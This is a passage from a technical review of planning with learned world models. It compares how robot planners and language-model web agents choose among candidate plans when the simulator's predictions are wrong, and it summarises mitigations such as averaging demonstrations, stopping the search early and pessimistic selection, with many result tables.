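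| Environment and simulator | Solved | Predicted cost | Real cost | Correlation of changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T, DINO-WM | 62 → 70 of 96 | 0.067 → 0.059 | 0.170 → 0.126 | 0.51 |
| Push-T, JEPA-WM | 68 → 70 of 96 | 0.081 → 0.072 | 0.112 → 0.109 | 0.24 |
| Metaworld, DINO-WM | 45 → 43 of 112 | 0.317 → 0.308 | 0.628 → 0.667 | −0.10 |
| Metaworld, JEPA-WM | 27 → 34 of 112 | 0.345 → 0.335 | 0.664 → 0.664 | −0.02 |

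The last column is the rank correlation, across tasks, between the change in predicted cost and the change in real cost. Before measuring the real costs of the larger search, Jia and colleagues predicted that this correlation would be above 0.2 in Push-T and below 0.2 in Metaworld, and it was for both simulators. In Metaworld, the larger search lowered the predicted cost in 108 of 112 tasks with either simulator, but it lowered the real cost in only 48 tasks with DINO-WM and 53 with JEPA-WM.

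The difference between the environments is statistically clear only for DINO-WM. For JEPA-WM, the 95% interval for the difference between the two correlations is −0.10 to 0.61. The numbers of solved tasks are weaker evidence. In Metaworld with DINO-WM, the larger search solved 11 new tasks and lost 13, which shows neither benefit nor harm. With JEPA-WM it solved 15 new tasks and lost 8, a net gain of seven, which is more than the three that the researchers had allowed for. That gain could also be chance, and nine of the 15 new successes were within half a centimetre of the 5 cm limit.

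### More candidates from a fixed set

A larger CEM run also searches in different places, so the previous test changes more than the number of candidates. Jia and colleagues therefore took sets of plans they had already executed, drew 400 random subsets of each size per task, and recorded how often the plan with the lowest predicted cost in each subset succeeded.

In Push-T, the simulator chose well at every set size. With all 900 candidates, its choice succeeded on 69% of tasks, out of a possible 73%, because the other sets contained no successful plan. In Metaworld, each of the 168 new tasks had a set of 30 excerpts, and 95% of the sets contained a successful plan. The table shows how often the plan chosen with DINO-WM succeeded.

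| Metaworld tasks | 1 excerpt | 5 excerpts | 30 excerpts | 30 excerpts, choice by real outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 45% | 54% | 50% | 80% |
| Third with the best ranking | 47% | 61% | 63% | 77% |
| Third with the worst ranking | 42% | 42% | 32% | 77% |

Across all tasks, success peaked between 5 and 12 excerpts and then fell slightly. Adding candidates raised success from 47% to 63% where the simulator ranked the excerpts well, but lowered it from 42% to 32% where the simulator ranked them badly. With JEPA-WM, success rose by the same amount in the third with the best rankings, from 40% to 56%, but fell less in the third with the worst, from 47% to 43%. In RoboCasa, success with DINO-WM fell from 57% to 52%, slightly below the rate for a random pick. Lu and colleagues similarly found that choices by predicted outcome stop improving as candidates are added.

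The researchers did this analysis after the results were known, and the split into thirds makes the contrast look stronger than it is. They sorted the tasks by the correlation between predicted and real costs for the same 30 excerpts, so tasks in which chance errors made bad excerpts look good ended up in the worst third. That third would show some decline even if the errors were independent of the plans' quality. The average over all tasks doesn't have this problem, but its change from one excerpt to 30 is small and uncertain. With DINO-WM, the increase was 8 solved tasks, with a 95% interval from 6 fewer to 22 more, compared with an increase of 58 when choosing by real outcomes.

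### Using demonstrations

If the labels are right, adding good candidates should fix search failures but not scoring failures. Jia and colleagues added 100 demonstration excerpts to CEM's final candidates and left the simulator and the cost unchanged. In Push-T, solved episodes rose from 62 to 78 with DINO-WM and from 68 to 82 with JEPA-WM. No solved episode became a failure, and all 30 newly solved episodes had been search failures. In Metaworld, the planner picked an excerpt in only one of 112 tasks with DINO-WM and in none with JEPA-WM, because CEM's overrated candidates scored better.

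When simulated outcomes lead a planner to choose badly, it may be better not to use them to choose. Jia and colleagues averaged the 30 closest excerpts action by action and executed the result without using the simulator. On 168 new tasks from 42 Metaworld families, they compared this average with other uses of the same 30 excerpts.

| Use of the 30 excerpts | Solved, DINO-WM | Solved, JEPA-WM |
|---|---|---|
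| Lowest predicted cost | 84 | 87 |
| Closest match, no simulator | 93 | 93 |
| Starting points for CEM | 92 | 89 |
| Average, no simulator | 127 | 127 |
| Lowest real cost, after executing all 30 | 134 | 135 |

Choosing by the average nearly matched choosing by real outcomes, which no planner could do in practice. The researchers had found the averaging method by trying ten variants on earlier tasks, but they fixed the method and their predictions before running these comparisons.

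The third proposition of the error model explains why averaging can help. Suppose each excerpt misses the target by a shared offset b plus its own random deviation with variance v. The expected squared error is b² + v for an excerpt chosen without useful information and b² + v/K for the mean of K excerpts. With b = 1 cm, v = 9 cm² and K = 30, these are 10 cm² and 1.3 cm². A planner with an exact simulator could do better still by choosing an excerpt whose deviation cancels the offset.

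Averaging works only if the excerpts scatter around one good plan. In Wall, the excerpts pass through the door at different times. Their average solved 3 of 64 tasks, compared with 59 for CEM when it started from excerpts. In Push-T, the average solved 44 of 96 tasks, compared with 80 and 79.

Much of the average's success in Metaworld also depends on the hand's goal position. The researchers select excerpts partly by where the hand should end, and the hand's position counts towards success. Without the goal position, the average solved 13 tasks instead of 127. When only the object counted towards success, the average still did better than choosing among the same excerpts with the simulator, solving 138 tasks compared with 108 for DINO-WM and 107 for JEPA-WM. However, its lead over CEM started from the excerpts was then small enough to be due to chance. A policy trained on the demonstrations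 did about as well as the average.

### Changing only the simulator's accuracy

The environments differ in many ways besides the accuracy of their simulators. Jia and colleagues therefore used only Push-T, kept the planner fixed, and rounded the predictor's weights to 6, 5, 4 or 3 bits. The image encoder and the cost function stayed the same, so only the predictions got worse. The table shows what share of CEM's failures on 32 tasks were scoring failures, and how many of 96 new episodes CEM solved when it started from excerpts.

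| Precision | Scoring failures, DINO-WM | Solved, DINO-WM | Scoring failures, JEPA-WM | Solved, JEPA-WM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 22% | 86 | 33% | 85 |
| 6 bits | 80% | 57 | 0% | 85 |
| 5 bits | 90% | 44 | 38% | 86 |
| 4 bits | 91% | 6 | 73% | 67 |
| 3 bits | 100% | 0 | 100% | 1 |

Less accurate predictions turned search failures into scoring failures within a single environment. JEPA-WM tolerated much coarser rounding than DINO-WM, so rounding to the same number of bits doesn't imply the same prediction error in both models.

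The average of 30 excerpts solved 53 episodes at every precision because it doesn't use the simulator. It was clearly better than CEM at 4 and 3 bits with DINO-WM and at 3 bits with JEPA-WM, and clearly worse at full precision with both. The data don't show exactly at which precision in between the better method changes. A rule fixed in advance chose CEM if the share of tasks CEM failed because of scoring was smaller than the share the average failed. Over all ten settings, this rule solved 678 of 960 episodes, compared with 530 for always using the average and 517 for always using CEM. Comparing the two methods' success rates on earlier tasks would have led to the same choices, so the labels weren't needed to make them, though they do explain the result.

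The labels also help somewhat to predict which method will repair an individual failure. Of the 188 failures that only one of the two methods repaired, the label matched the method that worked in 151, compared with about 136 expected from shuffled labels. This evidence comes almost entirely from DINO-WM.

In RoboCasa, the researchers made the simulators more accurate instead. They trained each one further on half of the kitchen demonstrations and tested it on tasks from the other half. CEM solved 82 of 90 tasks with DINO-WM, up from 75, and 84 with V-JEPA 2, up from 80. These tasks leave little room for improvement, since a robot that stands still solves 69 of them.

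They also tried a cost that compares the change the goal requires with the predicted change relative to standing still. With this cost, the probability that DINO-WM ranked a success above a failure on fixed sets of excerpts rose from 0.55 to 0.77. But a search that creates its own candidates can find errors that a fixed set doesn't contain, and CEM solved no more tasks when it searched for plans with a low value of the new cost. It solved 74 instead of 75 with DINO-WM and 80, as before, with V-JEPA 2.

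All of these experiments used simulated environments, and the evidence on search failures comes from two simple two-dimensional tasks. The Metaworld tasks are also shorter than the official ones, whose goals are 100 steps away, too far for a 30-step plan to reach.

### Choosing from 256 candidates

Rounding a simulator's weights is an artificial way to make it less accurate. A more natural cause of inaccuracy is training data that contain only the actions of skilled demonstrators. In *pico-WAM*, Pandya (2026) studied this with a small model for Push-T that predicts outcomes and contains a policy that proposes actions. The model receives the exact positions of the pusher and the block, so it doesn't have to recognize them in images.

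Pandya trained one version on 206 demonstrations and another on an equal mix of demonstrations and simulated variations with random changes to the recorded actions. Both versions scored the same 256 candidates, each 12 steps long, in 1,911 situations. The experiment used 15 training runs. Regret and disappointment are in units of cost, roughly pixels. Coverage is the largest share of the target that the block covered during an episode.

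| Measure | Demonstrations only | With varied actions |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error for demonstrated actions | 0.011 | 0.012 |
| Error in block position after ten random actions | 14.8 pixels | 7.1 pixels |
| Rank correlation of predicted and true cost | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Regret | 7.56 | 2.77 |
| Disappointment | 5.93 | 2.27 |
| Coverage, policy alone | 72.1% | 71.4% |
| Coverage, choosing among 256 candidates | 43.8% | 78.4% |

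The version with varied training data had just over a third of the other version's regret. The two were about equally accurate on demonstrated actions, so testing on recordings alone would not have shown this difference.

With the less accurate simulator, choosing among 256 candidates gave much lower coverage than following the policy, even though the policy's own proposal was one of the candidates. This looks like harm from selection, but the search also replans after every action, while the policy replans after every four.

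Even the better version still overestimated the plans it chose. In the episodes it controlled, those plans were predicted to make 10.9 pixels of progress on average but made 1.2. It also did not clearly outperform imitation. A policy trained only to copy the demonstrated actions reached 78.3% coverage, although the search completed the task more often, in 32.8% of episodes compared with 23.3%.

Pandya then replaced parts of the better version with the exact simulator. Using exact predictions to score the policy's unchanged proposals raised coverage by 12.2 percentage points, with gains in every training run. There was no detectable gain when exact predictions were used to make the proposals but learned ones still scored them. Errors in scoring, rather than in proposals, therefore limited this planner's coverage. The cost function also rewards the pusher for approaching the block, so part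 of the lower regret may reflect better approaches rather than better pushes.

### Gradient search and depth

All the planners above search by sampling. A planner can also calculate how the predicted result would change with each action and adjust the plan accordingly. This gradient search might be more efficient than random sampling at finding errors that make a plan look better than it is.

*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (Younger, 2026) tested this with a simulated robot that has to reach a series of goals without entering hazards. Its gradient search starts from a plan found by a small sampling search. It then approximates the simulator with a linear model near the current plan, finds the best plan for that approximation, and repeats this up to 40 times. Younger compared it with CEM and with MPPI, a similar sampling planner that gives better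 sequences more weight. Both samplers had about as much computing time as the gradient search, enough to try at least 65,536 sequences in each of six rounds.

Younger measured optimism as the average disappointment over the executed plans, where disappointment is a plan's predicted return minus the return the robot received.

| Depth | Lowest optimism of any planner | Highest optimism of any planner |
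|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.05 | 2.19 |
| 20 | 2.20 | 2.44 |
| 30 | 2.41 | 2.56 |

Gradient search with a sampled start was within the samplers' range at depths 10 and 20. At depth 30 it was 0.02 above that range, but its differences from the samplers were within the margin of error. Without a sampled start, gradient search was the most optimistic planner at depths 20 and 30. Overall, Younger found no clear sign that the main method exploited the simulator's errors more than sampling did.

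Optimism rose with depth, but selection may explain only a small part of it. The promised return includes an estimate of all rewards beyond the last simulated step, and this estimate is deliberately trained to favour better-than-average outcomes. The discount factor of 0.99 gives the estimate a weight of 0.90 at depth 10 and 0.74 at depth 30. If the estimate were equally optimistic at all depths, the simulated steps would account for more of the rise than the table suggests. However, each depth had a separately trained simulator, so the rise could also reflect differences between simulators.

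The same study shows how little a very large number of candidates can change. At depth 10, increasing the samplers' sequences per round from 512 to 65,536 had these effects on the easier of two tasks:

| Planner | Return | Episodes with a safety violation |
|---|---|---|
| MPPI | 0.87 → 1.15 | 23% → 24% |
| CEM | 0.98 → 0.94 | 18% → 26% |

Each figure comes from 120 episodes, so even CEM's increase in violations could be due to chance. The robot has only two controls and measures distances directly instead of using camera images, so the results may not carry over to visual planners with many joints to control.

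### Choosing among ten predicted videos

Video generators are slower, so planners that use them can compare far fewer candidates. *Pelican-Sim 1.0* (2026), from the Beijing Innovation Center of Humanoid Robotics, describes a generator trained on about a million robot recordings and adapted with 500 more from the test tasks. In the selection experiment, a fixed policy proposed up to ten complete action sequences. The generator produced a video of each outcome, and a vision-language model rated the videos. A simulated robot then executed the highest-rated sequence without replanning.

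The researchers also executed every candidate from the same starting state, which shows how often a perfect selector would have succeeded. The results cover five tasks with 200 starting states each.

| Candidates | Seconds per decision | Chosen candidate succeeds | Perfect selector succeeds | Planner fails although a success was available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2 | 43.2% | 43.2% | 0% |
| 2 | 5.3 | 51.2% | 52.6% | 2.7% of such cases |
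| 4 | 5.5 | 58.0% | 60.4% | 4.0% |
| 8 | 10.7 | 62.5% | 66.4% | 5.9% |
| 10 | 15.9 | 63.8% | 68.1% | 6.3% |

As the number of candidates grew, the planner missed an available success more often, but its results still improved with each increase. It consistently obtained between 83% and 86% of the possible gain over a single candidate. The normal model of the optimizer's curse also predicts a constant share, although it describes continuous values rather than success and failure. Alrasheed and colleagues' gain from choosing among eight proposed robot actions is consistent with this benefit of selecting carefully from a policy's proposals.

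Most of the gain depended on the accuracy of the simulator. With the same ten candidates and rating model, another video generator, Ctrl-World, raised success only to 52.3%. When the rating model received the starting image and a drawing of the planned motion but no predicted outcome, success was 48.7%. The rating model correctly classified 91.4% of generated videos as showing a success or not, so some of the remaining failures may come from rating errors rather than errors in the videos.

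Ten candidates are also too few to reveal overrating errors that affect only one proposal in 1,000.

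## Experiments with language models as simulators

Researchers have also tested agents that use a language model as their simulator, varying the number of candidates, the depth and the simulator's accuracy. This evidence is weaker because many of the comparisons use only one or two hundred tasks.

### One model in three roles

In an example from Gu and colleagues, WebDreamer evaluates three actions on a shopping site: clicking "Office Products", clicking "Electronics" and typing "Disk" into a text box. A language model proposes the actions, describes their effects and rates the results, with different information provided for each task.

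1. To propose actions, it receives a screenshot, the user's task and a numbered list of the buttons, links and text boxes on the page.
2. To simulate an action, it receives the screenshot and the action.
3. To score the result, it receives the task, the earlier actions, the screenshot and the predicted changes.

"Electronics" gets the highest average score, 0.8, so the agent clicks it.

GPT-4o can propose actions, simulate their outcomes and score them. *Web Agents with World Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes the WMA agent, which uses separately trained models for simulation and scoring. Its simulator, a version of Llama with eight billion parameters, learned from about 14,000 recorded page changes. Its scorer learned to estimate progress through a task from demonstrations in which, for example, the third of ten actions has a value of 0.3.

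The written prediction seems to help the scorer. When Gu and colleagues removed the simulation and had the model score the actions directly, the agent did only slightly better than one that acts without planning, and clearly worse than the full WebDreamer. In a similar test by Chae and colleagues, WMA solved 44 of 200 tasks with predictions and 36 without them.

### Invented pages and other errors

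Chae and colleagues collected 50 wrong predictions from WMA's simulator and sorted them by type.

| Error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Content that should not be there | 42% | Products that the shop does not sell |
| Misunderstanding how a page works | 26% | Correct search results although the old search term is still in the box |
| Too general | 24% | A page with various functions for managing orders |
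| Other | 8% | A page from further ahead in the task |

If the model invents a product and it is the one the user wants, the planner overrates the action because the described page looks like success. Descriptions that are too general cause a different problem because they make different actions look alike. The sample contains only wrong predictions, so it doesn't show how often predictions are wrong.

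*GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) compared language models' predictions of how software would respond to an action with the real software's response. The best of 20 models, GPT-6 Astra, got 49.57% of 1,632 cases right. Averaged over all models, accuracy was 43% when the action changed nothing and 5% when it also changed objects that it didn't name, such as when closing a customer's account cancels the customer's orders. These figures probably overstate the errors in ordinary steps, because the researchers designed most cases to test a particular difficulty and counted one wrong value as a failure even if it wouldn't affect an agent's choice.

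Text can also leave out the state that determines later results. Long, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, give the example of deleting a file, which may print nothing. If the agent tries to read the file many steps later, the simulator has to return an error. Their simulator keeps a separate record of the state and updates it after every action. Actions that an agent chose with this simulator were valid in the real environment more often than actions chosen with an ordinary prompted simulator.

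Another common error is to overestimate how often plans will succeed. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, found this when they tested language models on Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players write their orders in secret and reveal them together. The main difficulty was predicting the other players. A trained model with eight billion parameters predicted the whole next board correctly in 65% of cases when it was given everyone's orders, but in only 21% when it was given just one player's. In the phases when armies move, no model did better than assuming that the other players do nothing.

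Other kinds of simulators show this optimism too. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) describes a robot simulator that had adapted to its surroundings using only successful demonstrations. It predicted success for 65 of 71 action sequences that had failed at a task with a cup, according to an automatic measure. The measure may overcount successes, since on 15 other failures it counted 13 predictions as successes and human judges counted eight. *MiraBench* (2026) found the same tendency in a video generator, which showed a robot lifting a milk carton that the robot had failed to lift in reality.

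Language models do not always predict success. In *GlobeBench*, they were right more often when the correct response was an error message or a refusal (53%) than when the action worked (16%). Most of that gap arose because the error cases were shorter and simpler, and the gap shrank to less than five percentage points among comparable cases. Saban and colleagues also note that *EnvSimBench* (2026), a similar benchmark, found simulators that blocked valid actions by inventing a rule violation.

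A third possible problem is that the scorer makes the same mistakes as the simulator. If GPT-4o describes a product that the shop doesn't sell because such shops usually sell it, GPT-4o as the scorer may also rate the description as plausible. A robot planner that scores outcomes by their distance to a goal picture doesn't rely on such knowledge. WebDreamer's instructions warn the scorer that the predicted changes may be wrong. The problem is still a hypothesis, and the closest test, by Chae and colleagues, doesn't support it. A scorer trained from the same Llama model as the simulator led to 13.5% success, compared with 12.7% for GPT-4o-mini. But the Llama scorer had also received special training, which could hide a disadvantage of using the same model.

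### More candidates

In 2024, Chae and colleagues found that WMA's success rate rose with the number of actions it sampled, and suggested that sampling even more might help further. Lu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths*, tested up to 16 candidates on text-based tasks from ALFWorld (household tasks such as heating or moving an object) and ScienceWorld (simple experiments).

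Their agent predicts the result of each candidate action one step ahead, and a language model gives each result a cost from 0 to 100. Each candidate then receives a weight proportional to e^(−cost/λ). With λ = 10, a candidate whose cost is 10 points lower than another's has 2.7 times the weight. A final language model receives the candidates, predictions and weights, and chooses the action. The agent also stores notes from earlier steps and tasks, and uses them to propose candidates, predict results and choose actions.

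The table shows how many tasks the agent solved on a single try.

| N | ALFWorld, of 134 | ScienceWorld, of 90 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 39 | 120 |
| 2 | 80 | 35 | 115 |
| 4 | 83 | 36 | 119 |
| 8 | 88 | 42 | 130 |
| 16 | 86 | 38 | 124 |

Eight candidates gave the best result on both sets, and increasing the number to 16 didn't help. The differences are small enough that they could be due to chance, and the total dips between one candidate and two. With five tries per task on ScienceWorld, the agent solved 62 tasks at least once with 16 candidates and 54 with eight.

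Comparing candidates explains little of the agent's success. ReAct, an agent that reasons about each action but doesn't simulate it, solved 55 tasks. The new agent solved 120 with a single candidate and 130 at N = 8, so 65 of the 75 tasks it gained over ReAct didn't require a choice between candidates. Even with one candidate, the final model can use the prediction and the stored notes to change the action.

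A plateau as N grows could have causes other than the optimizer's curse. Even a perfect selector gains less and less from extra candidates, as in the *Pelican-Sim 1.0* experiment. A language model may also list its best ideas first, so that the ninth to sixteenth proposals are mostly worse. Finally, the agent doesn't always take the candidate with the lowest predicted cost, and it followed the highest weight in only 78% to 84% of decisions.

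To demonstrate the curse, the researchers would have to compare the predicted and real results of the chosen actions at each N. Whether 16 candidates are enough to cause overoptimization depends on how many candidates are overrated. In the earlier model with two probabilities, a planner with 16 candidates chooses an overrated one in 1.6% of decisions if one candidate in 1,000 is overrated, but in 56% if one in 20 is.

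The tests with different values of λ are some evidence against strong overoptimization at N = 8. With λ = 1, a 10-point advantage multiplies a candidate's weight by about 22,000, so almost all the weight goes to the candidate with the lowest predicted cost. If that low cost were usually a simulator error, the agent should have done worse than at higher values of λ. It solved 132 tasks, compared with 130 at λ = 10 and 115 at λ = 50, where the predicted costs hardly affect the weights.

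### Deeper simulation

To simulate more than one step, WebDreamer also has to propose actions on pages that exist only as descriptions. Gu and colleagues tested depths of one, two and three steps on live websites. All three did better than acting without planning, but the advantage was smaller at two and three steps.

They attribute this mainly to invented actions. When the language model proposes the second action, it tends to choose one that seems useful for the task, even if the predicted page doesn't offer it. The simulated path then appears to lead towards the goal whatever the first click was, so the paths become harder to tell apart. They also mention errors that accumulate across steps.

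Bad first clicks gain more in score than good ones, because an invented action can make up for a bad click. The real differences between the scores therefore shrink, and small rating errors can decide the choice. This differs from the case where a few lucky errors lift one bad plan above the rest.

*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) shows how common invented actions can be. An agent based on a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, received a list of the possible actions on each live web page, but 32.6% of its 2,071 actions weren't on the list. Many were clicks on elements the page didn't have, such as "Search" or "Find". A real website can't carry out such a click, but a simulator may still describe a result. The experiment supports Gu and colleagues' explanation only indirectly, since it used a different model and real pages.

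Later work gives mixed evidence on how many steps ahead simulators can predict well. Li and colleagues report that R-WoM, a system that looks up tutorials before it simulates, makes useful predictions for up to three steps on a set of desktop computer tasks, but its predictions then get worse. *From Word to World* (2025) found that trained simulators can stay consistent over much longer sequences if their training data cover the environment well. According to Li and colleagues, such simulators predict about 99% of single steps correctly in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld. If errors were independent, 30 predictions in a row would all be correct 74% of the time at that accuracy, whereas at 50% accuracy per step, even three in a row would be correct only 12.5% of the time.

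Two of the newest agents don't help settle the question because both simulate only one step. Lu, Gao and colleagues chose this to keep their agent simple and efficient, while Shen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction*, based their choice on the WebDreamer results.

### Better simulators

The effect of a simulator's accuracy is easiest to see when researchers replace the simulator and keep the other models the same. Gu and colleagues did this with WebDreamer on three sets of web tasks. One simulator was Dreamer-7B, a version of Qwen2-VL-7B that they trained on 3.1 million page changes.

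| Simulator | VisualWebArena, 233 tasks | Online-Mind2Web, 100 tasks | Mind2Web-Live, 104 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 26% | 20.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 17.2% | 31% | 19.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 21.0% | 31% | 18.3% |
| Dreamer-7B | 21.9% | 35% | 24.0% |
| GPT-4o | 23.6% | 37% | 25.0% |

Without the extra training, the small simulator was no better than using no simulator on two of the three sets. The training improved it on all three, but by only 4 to 11 tasks per set.

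In *RLVR-World*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) also changed only the simulator. DeepSeek-V3 proposed and scored the actions throughout, and the simulator was a much smaller model that listed the expected changes to a page. They trained it first on examples, then with reinforcement learning that rewarded lists matching the real changes.

| Measure | After examples | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
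| Predicted changes that really happened | 49.0% | 72.8% |
| Combined accuracy (F1) | 49.9% | 65.1% |
| Tasks solved | 12.1% | 14.3% |

F1 combines the share of predicted changes that happened with the share of actual changes that the simulator predicted. The first share improved much more than the second, so the extra training mainly reduced invented changes. The agent's success rate rose by only 2.2 percentage points, and chance may explain part of that. Many of the corrected errors may not have affected the choice of action.

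Li and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which a small error matters a lot. A predicted shop page can match the real one almost word for word but omit the product the user wants. A very different description that includes the product would lead to the right action.

Giving the simulator better information doesn't always help. When Lu, Gao and colleagues gave only their simulator access to notes from earlier experience, the number of solved tasks rose from 76 to 92 in ALFWorld but fell from 35 to 33 in ScienceWorld.

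### When no candidate is good enough

A planner that always takes the best-scoring candidate has to act even if all of them look bad. WAC, a web agent by Shen and colleagues, can instead request new proposals. It simulates each candidate and has a judge rate the result 0, 0.5 or 1. If no rating reaches a set threshold, the agent sends the judge's reasons back to the model that proposes actions, keeps the best earlier candidates and tries again. After a fixed number of rounds, it takes the candidate with the highest rating so far. WAC can also get advice from the simulator before it proposes anything.

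| Agent | VisualWebArena, 233 tasks | Online-Mind2Web, 300 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 22.7% | 12.7% |
| WebDreamer | 22.7% | 14.7% |
| WAC | 24.5% | 16.0% |

All three agents used the same language model, and WAC solved four more tasks than WebDreamer on each set. To find the source of the gain, Shen and colleagues added the two new parts to WebDreamer one at a time on 56 tasks. WebDreamer solved 18 tasks on its own, 19 with new proposals, and 20 with the simulator's advice as well. A gain of one task per part is too small to show that either part works. WAC also solved 20 when it started from one proposal instead of several, so generating new proposals may be able to replace starting with a larger set.

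Regenerating rejected proposals doesn't remove the judge's overrating errors. Suppose each new proposal has a 10% chance of being good and passing the judge, and a 5% chance of being bad and passing anyway. A third of the approved actions are then bad, however many rounds the agent uses. The share could be higher in practice because the judge's reasons shape the next proposals, as earlier scores shape later candidates in CEM. The agent may therefore move towards actions that satisfy the judge without being good.

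### Separating simulator error from scoring error

Most of these experiments can't separate wrong predictions from wrong ratings. Varying N or adding regeneration changes how the agent uses the scores, whichever error makes them wrong. Lu, Gao and colleagues also prove a bound on regret, but its error term combines the two. *GlobeBench* measures simulator error alone, but not how it affects an agent's choices. Gu and colleagues and Wu and colleagues changed only the simulator, so their results show that its errors cause some failures, but not how many would remain with a perfect simulator.

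An early test by Chae and colleagues comes closer to isolating scoring error. They showed GPT-4o ten possible actions and the page each would lead to, so no simulator was involved. The model picked the correct action 73% of the time, compared with 53% when it saw only the current page.

On VisualWebArena, WebDreamer solved 23.6% of tasks, compared with 26.2% for a tree search that visited the real pages and 17.6% for an agent without planning. The gap between WebDreamer and the tree search suggests that perfect predictions would add little, but the comparison is rough because the tree search also explored further ahead and took two to three times as many steps.

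A cleaner test would score the same candidates twice with the same scorer, once on predicted outcomes and once on real ones, as Zhang and Li did for robots. Diplomacy suits this test because a program can apply the rules to any set of orders, even orders that nobody gave. Ni and colleagues found that simulators helped less in choosing between actions when given only one player's orders than when given everyone's. Only the simulators' information changed, so the loss comes from their predictions.

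## Selection rules that allow for simulator error

A planner with an imperfect simulator can choose better by changing how it uses the scores, for example through Bayesian shrinkage. Designers can also reduce the effect of simulator error by using shorter horizons, averaged demonstrations, or replanning from new observations. Jia and colleagues averaged demonstrations, and replanning raised success in PointMaze in Zhang and Li's tests. Researchers have proposed five further rules, each of which removes a different part of the error.

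### Stopping the search early

If extra candidates eventually do harm, the planner can draw fewer of them. It has to decide when to stop from the scores alone, because it doesn't know which candidates are good. Yano and colleagues propose this procedure for best-of-N:

1. Draw and score at least 32 candidates.
2. Fit a mixture of two normal distributions to the scores. Treat the one with the higher mean as the correct candidates and the other as the incorrect ones.
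3. If the lower distribution has the larger spread, estimate n*, the point at which the highest incorrect score catches up with the highest correct one.
4. Stop if the number of candidates has reached n*. Otherwise draw more, up to the planned maximum, and fit the mixture again.
5. Choose the candidate with the highest score so far.

Suppose the two distributions have means of 0.7 and 0.4 and spreads of 0.1 and 0.2. The formula for n* then gives e^4.5, so the planner stops at 90 candidates. If the second spread is 0.15 instead of 0.2, n* is about 66 million and the planner never stops early.

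The table compares the rule with ordinary best-of-N on mathematics and programming problems, with a planned maximum of 8,192 answers. "Affected" problems are those where overoptimization occurred.

| Reward model | All problems, no stopping | All problems, early stopping | Affected problems, no stopping | Affected problems, early stopping | Answers saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.7 billion parameters | 37.3% | 37.3% | 3.7% | 7.9% | 28% |
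| Skywork, 4 billion | 37.5% | 37.6% | 17.9% | 20.0% | 21% |
| Skywork, 8 billion | 39.5% | 39.4% | 4.9% | 8.6% | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 34.3% | 35.0% | 5.7% | 11.6% | 32% |

The rule reduced the number of answers drawn by a fifth to a third, with almost no loss in overall accuracy. But on the affected problems, it recovered only 29% to 44% of the accuracy lost between N = 32 and N = 8,192. One likely reason is that n* can be far larger than the N with the highest accuracy. The rule also keeps every candidate already drawn, so an overrated one among the first 32 can still be selected.

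The rule depends on correct answers having the higher mean score, which was not true in 11% of the cases that Yano and colleagues examined. In most of those, the incorrect answers also had the larger spread, so the rule doesn't stop the search and accuracy falls as it would without the rule. In 1.4% of all cases, the incorrect answers had the higher mean and the smaller spread. Accuracy in these cases would recover at large N, but stopping early can prevent that. Requiring the two means to differ by at least 1 point on the reward model's scale reduces these harmful cases to 0.4%, but also reduces the share of cases in which the rule can help from 71% to 57%.

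Yano and colleagues tested only language-model answers. In a robot planner, the two fitted distributions might correspond to rim grasps and handle grasps instead of successes and failures, and n* would then have little meaning.

### Choosing less greedily

Best-of-N has a single setting, N, which controls both how thoroughly the planner searches and how much it relies on the highest scores. Huang and colleagues' InferenceTimePessimism algorithm separates the two by adding a second setting, here called κ, which controls how cautiously the planner treats high scores.

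The algorithm gives each candidate a multiplier, which states how many times as likely the planner should be to choose it as the source is to propose it:

multiplier = max(0, (S(a) − λ)/κ)

Candidates that score below the cutoff λ are never chosen. With R as the maximum score, the planner works as follows.

1. It draws N candidates from a fixed source and scores them.
2. It sets λ so that the multipliers of these candidates average 1.
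3. It goes through candidates in random order and accepts each one that scores above λ with probability (S(a) − λ)/(R − λ).
4. It executes the first candidate it accepts.

The earlier model with two probabilities shows why this helps. Suppose 10% of candidates are good and score 0.8, one in 1,000 is bad but scores 1, and the rest are mediocre and score 0.2. With κ = 0.05, λ is 0.31. The planner accepts 71% of the good candidates it considers and every bad one, but it usually reaches a good one first. The table shows what it chooses when N is large.

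| κ | Good | Mediocre | Overrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 79% | 0% | 21% |
| 0.05 | 98.6% | 0% | 1.4% |
| 0.5 | 21% | 79% | 0.2% |

With κ = 0.05, the multiplier never exceeds 14, so adding candidates doesn't make the planner more likely to choose an overrated one. Best-of-N, by contrast, almost always chooses an overrated candidate when N is large. A κ that is too small brings back much of the bias toward overrated candidates, and one that is too large makes the planner choose mediocre plans.

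The guarantee has the same form. As in the bound for best-of-N, ε is the typical error of the scores and C the coverage of a better source. Once N exceeds roughly (R/κ) · log(R/(κε)), regret is, apart from a constant factor, at most

√C · ε + κ · C + ε²/κ

The second term is the regret due to caution, and the third is the regret due to trusting wrong scores. N doesn't appear in the bound, so a larger search cannot push regret past it. Regret can still rise with N if it starts below the bound.

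With κ = ε/√C, all three terms equal √C · ε, which matches the best any method can guarantee. For ε = 0.01, C = 10 and R = 1, their sum is about 0.09, compared with 0.33 for best-of-N at its best N. The algorithm needs about 3,300 candidates, compared with 277 for best-of-N, again ignoring constant factors. Huang and colleagues note that with a penalty on KL divergence instead, there can be no setting that gives this guarantee, and the number of candidates needed would grow exponentially with R/κ.

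The table compares the algorithm at its best κ with best-of-N at N = 8,192 on GSM8K. It gives the change in accuracy relative to a random answer, with the reward models in order of size.

| Reward model | Phi-3-Mini, best-of-N | Phi-3-Mini, pessimistic | Mistral-7B, best-of-N | Mistral-7B, pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
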